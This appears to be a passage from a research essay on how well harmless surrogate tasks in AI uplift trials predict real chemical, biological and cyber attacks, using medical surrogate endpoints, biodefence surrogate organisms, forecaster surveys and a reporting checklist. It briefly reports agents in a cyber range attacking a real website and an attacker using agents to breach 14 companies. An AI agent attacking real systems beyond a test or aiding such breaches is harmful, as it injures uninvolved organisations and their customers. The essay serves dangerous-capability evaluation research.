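Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure for strokes or tumour shrinkage for survival. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. Medical researchers have a better chance of solving the problem than the organisers of an uplift trial, because they can often wait and measure the real outcome, such as the number of strokes.

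In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice gave a strict definition of a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the methods, explains, a test for no effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for no effect on the true outcome. His central condition is that the surrogate captures everything the treatment does to that outcome. For an outcome that people either reach or don't, it amounts to

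P(true outcome | surrogate result, arm) = P(true outcome | surrogate result)

Once researchers know a person's surrogate result, knowing which arm the person was in should not help them predict the true outcome any better. The earlier example in which organisers supplied the materials fails this test, because novices with the agent were twice as likely to be able to obtain the materials themselves. Two people in different arms with the same surrogate result would therefore have had different chances of completing the attack.

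Few surrogates can meet this condition. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* adds that a single trial usually has too little statistical power to check it. Researchers therefore began to combine many trials to test whether a surrogate meets two requirements: patients with better surrogate results must also have better outcomes, and treatments with larger effects on the surrogate must also have larger effects on the outcome.

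Blood pressure, for example, is used as a surrogate for strokes, heart failure and deaths. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure went with proportionally larger reductions in all three. But the relation differed between classes of drugs, and Manyara and colleagues think researchers need more evidence before applying it to a procedure that lowers blood pressure by treating nerves near the kidneys. Similarly, a surrogate that worked for chatbots would need checking again for agents.

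In a review of cancer trials that Manyara and colleagues cite, 52% of the surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less with the effect on survival, which the review classed as low. Only 23% reached 0.85. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept 0.25 in their appendix, which is far below the 0.7 that the review classed as low.

Combining trials also yields the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would justify predicting an effect on the true outcome. Suppose many pairs of harmless tasks showed that the gain on the more realistic task is about 0.6 times the gain on the simpler one, give or take 12 percentage points. The gain on the simpler task would then have to exceed 20 points to predict any gain on the more realistic one, because 0.6 × 20 = 12. The 30-point gain in the invented trial with 40 people per arm would predict a gain of 18 points, with a range from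 6 to 30. The true range would be wider, because a trial of that size doesn't measure the 30 points precisely.

A company that wants to show its agent is safe needs the opposite threshold. If it regards a gain of 20 points on the realistic task as dangerous, the gain on the simpler task must be below about 13 points (0.6 × 13.3 + 12 = 20). Again, this applies to the target task only if the relation between the harmless tasks also holds for that task.

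The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how badly a plausible surrogate can mislead. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected drugs that suppress the beats to save lives. The drugs had already suppressed the extra beats in the patients whom the researchers randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, so the surrogate result was good before the comparison began. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that 63 of the 755 patients who received encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo (3.5%). The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths.

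Extra beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also harmed patients in some other way. An agent could likewise raise the success rate on the surrogate task but lower it in a real attack. Suppose the agent raises success on an undefended range from 15% to 45%, but real defenders stop 80% of the attacks made with the agent and 30% of those made without it. Real attacks would then succeed 9% of the time with the agent and 10.5% of the time without it, so U would be 0.9 instead of 3.0.

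CAST also led to an error in the other direction. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended its result from people with a recent heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. The warning was justified for the original patients. Likewise, if an uplift trial finds a surrogate misleading, the surrogate may still work for other participants or other agents.

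### Harmless organisms in biodefence research

Researchers who study how to detect or clean up dangerous microbes often experiment on harmless ones. *Criteria for Selection of Surrogates Used To Study the Fate and Control* (Sinclair, Rose and colleagues, 2012) defines a surrogate as an organism, particle or substance used to study what happens to a pathogen in a particular environment. Even an inert particle can therefore be a good surrogate if the experiment concerns only a property it shares with the pathogen.

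*Surrogate strains of human pathogens for field release* sorts candidate surrogates into weakened strains of the pathogen, harmless species genetically close to it, and harmless species genetically distant from it. The weakened strains imitate the pathogen best but may not be entirely safe. *Identifying experimental surrogates for Bacillus anthracis spores* rejects even non-pathogenic strains of that species for environmental experiments, partly because detectors might mistake them for an attack or miss a real attack among them. A cyber range that copies a real company too faithfully has a comparable problem. In one case, the agents attacked a real website that shared the invented target's name.

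A surrogate isn't valid just because it is similar to the target. *Investigation on Potential ESKAPE Surrogates for 222 and 254 nm Irradiation Experiments* compared the dose of ultraviolet light needed to kill harmless bacteria with published doses for related hospital pathogens. A surrogate met the study's standard if its average dose fell within the middle half of the published values for the pathogen, and nearly half of the bacterium-wavelength combinations did. The study concludes that a surrogate that works in one experiment may not work in another. Its standard is rather strict, because even a new measurement of the pathogen itself would fall outside that range about half the time.

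*Dataset for selecting surrogates of emerging biothreat pathogens in laboratory research* (Alfredo, Garrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of more than 12,000 bacteria and 7,000 viruses that researchers can filter by features such as family, structure and required containment level. The team validated it by comparing its search results with a supplier's catalogue. This shows whether a laboratory could obtain the suggested organisms, but not whether they behave like the pathogen. Designers of a database of surrogate tasks could make the same mistake if they checked only that the task descriptions were complete.

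Biodefence researchers can check a surrogate against the real pathogen, which organisers of uplift trials cannot do with their target task. A specialised laboratory can expose the pathogen to the same disinfectant and compare the results. Biodefence researchers also know which direction of error is safe. If the surrogate is harder to kill than the pathogen, a disinfectant that works on the surrogate should work on the pathogen too. Uplift trials have no such simple rule, because a harder surrogate can either lower or raise U.

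The practice of choosing a surrogate for one property at a time does carry over. The organisers could claim only that a task tests whether novices can follow a long laboratory procedure, and give evidence for that. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that the task resembles a biological attack as a whole.

### Restricted tests and recorded attacks

Trained staff at a government laboratory that may legally handle dangerous materials could further test whether surrogate results carry over. They could perform one step of the surrogate task and the corresponding step with the real material, under full containment and without combining it with any other step. If they succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with the surrogate but only 5 of 10 with the real material, the organisers would have some evidence that the surrogate was too easy.

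Such a test would measure difficulty for experts, not uplift for novices. A complication that a skilled worker handles easily might stop a novice, so novices' success rate could fall much more than experts'. Testing novices directly would be indefensible because they would have to handle the dangerous material. The results would probably stay secret, so outsiders would have to trust the laboratory, and other countries might mistake the work for a weapons programme.

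Restricted tests make more sense for cyberattacks. A government team could copy an important real system exactly, isolate the copy and let novices with agents attack it. Because the software would be identical, the test would differ from a real attack mainly in the defenders, the attackers' fear of arrest and the lack of a connection to the outside world. However, the logs would be very sensitive, since they might describe a working attack on the original.

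Records of real attacks offer a check that requires no dangerous experiment. Gupta and colleagues used databases of past plots and thefts to set the level at which experts' ratings of the AI-assisted plans would cause concern. The last column gives the average likelihood that a plan would lead to the use of a weapon or the delivery of nuclear material, using the lower of the technical and operational experts' estimates.

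| Domain | Recorded cases | Cases that got that far | Experts' rating of AI-assisted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 plots | 214 (55%) | 11% |
| Biological | 89 plots | 23 (26%) | 7% |
| Radiological | 42 plots | 3 (7%) | 23% |
| Nuclear material | 23 thefts or transfers | 4 not recovered (17%) | 8% |

The experts rated the radiological plans highest, although recorded radiological plots had the lowest success rate. The model may have helped most with these plans, or the experts may have judged paper plans too generously. The historical record is also limited, since 3 successes in 42 plots are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 19%.

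The ratings for casualties raise more doubt. For the chemical plans, the lower rating was 11% both for using a weapon and for causing mass casualties, as if nearly every use would cause them. In the database, only 11 of the 214 chemical plots that reached use (about 5%) caused 100 or more casualties. The difference may be partly because every plan in the study aimed at mass casualties, while many real plotters probably had smaller aims. But it also suggests that the experts' ratings are a poor substitute for observed success.

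Historical cases are a better check on the control arm, because most recorded attackers had no AI. If half of the novices without AI complete a surrogate for a task that determined attackers have rarely managed, the surrogate is probably too easy. Gupta and colleagues compared historical cases only with plans that people wrote or revised with the model. Comparing them with the plans written without the model would have tested the experts' calibration more directly.

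Even a good match would provide little evidence about U, because the record has no randomly assigned groups. The databases also omit undiscovered plots and mix novices with trained people. Cybercrime records have a similar gap. The attacker who used agents to breach 14 companies left detailed logs, but nobody knows how many others tried this and failed.

Such logs can still show where attackers get stuck. If novices in the dummy-records trial usually fail to find the right server, but seized logs show real attackers finding it easily and then failing to copy the data, the surrogate doesn't reproduce the real bottleneck. The organisers could write down in advance which step they expect to stop real attackers, then check that prediction against new cases as they become public. This doesn't require knowing the total number of attacks, although the public cases may not be typical.

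### What forecasters expect

When researchers cannot measure transfer, they can ask people to estimate it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute about the Active Site trial. The 77 respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Outbreaks from laboratory accidents counted, as well as those from attacks.

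Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents also considered what they would think if someone repeated the trial with newer models and found a larger effect.

| Hypothetical success rate with AI | Median probability of an outbreak |
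|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the second row, 5% of the internet arm succeed, so U is 5. Parry and colleagues summarise this as a fivefold uplift that goes with a doubling of the risk. This doesn't have to mean that the forecasters expect less than half of the uplift to carry over. The figures fit a straight line fairly well, with every 10 additional percentage points of success adding about 0.2 percentage points of risk. On that line, a risk of about 0.2% would remain even if no novice succeeded, perhaps because of accidents and trained attackers. The part of the risk that depends on novices would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, which is also fivefold. This reading is rough, because the figures are rounded medians from people who may have reasoned quite differently.

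GovAI's scenario of a 10-point gain among science and engineering graduates implies about 0.85 points of additional risk, roughly four times what the forecasters' line implies. The two estimates cover different people and kinds of outbreak, but the gap shows how widely informed judgments about the same step can differ.

Most respondents also thought that success in the trial's tasks would correlate strongly with success at a complete virus-production procedure over several months. They saw a weaker connection between the trial and outbreaks, which makes sense because an outbreak also depends on how many people want to cause one and on what happens after the laboratory work.

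The survey collects judgments about transfer but does not measure it. The median virologist expected 40% of the chatbot arm to complete the surrogate's core tasks, and the actual figure was 5.2%. The median superforecaster came closer, at 16%, but that doesn't show that superforecasters are better at judging the step from the laboratory to an outbreak. Nobody will be able to score that judgment soon, because forecasts of 0.3% and 0.7% will both look reasonable if no outbreak happens in 2028.

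The estimates became much more similar in the second round. Parry and colleagues interpret this as growing consensus, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some may simply have moved towards the group. A future survey could separate the two influences by showing the trial results to everyone and the other forecasts to only half of the respondents.

### What a trial report should state about transfer

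The medical checklist by Manyara and colleagues adapts well to uplift trials, because researchers can meet most of its items by being open about the surrogate, without having validated it. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of medical trials published in 2005 and 2006, in which only 37 of 109 reports that relied on a surrogate discussed its validity. The table applies the main items to the invented trial with dummy customer records.

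| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The surrogate outcome and the target, in the abstract | Novices copied invented records from an isolated network. The target task is stealing and selling real customers' records |
| The reason for using a surrogate | A real theft would be illegal and would harm the customers |
| The evidence that results carry over | No direct evidence. Results on single puzzles predicted those on the range for four of five agents |
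| The context in which that evidence holds | Novices with one version of the agent, attacking a small firm that nobody monitors |
| Whether the sample size relates to the target | The trial can detect a gain of 30 points on the surrogate. Nobody knows what gain on the target this corresponds to |
| How the surrogate affects the interpretation | The success rate is probably too high for a complete theft and sale, because the trial left out the sale |
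| The next test | A repeat on a consenting firm's network, and a comparison with logs from real cases |

The organisers should write these statements before the trial begins. Otherwise, once the results are known, a company whose agent did well could argue that the surrogate was unrealistic, and a critic could argue that it was too hard. A companion checklist, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, covers trial protocols. Sensitive details can go into a restricted version, but the public report should state how strong the evidence for transfer is.

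Manyara and colleagues also want researchers to tell participants, before they enrol, that a trial uses a surrogate. They found no published medical trial that had done this well. In an uplift trial, participants should know that their harmless task stands in for a dangerous one, because some may not want to practise the skills involved or contribute to such research. The consent form can explain this in general terms without identifying the attack.

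The wording of the main result matters as much as the checklist. "The agent raised success on this task from 15% to 45%" describes what the organisers observed. "The agent triples the risk of data theft" also claims that the result transfers, so it should appear only with evidence of transfer. If there is no such evidence, the abstract should state that, because many readers will never reach the limitations section.
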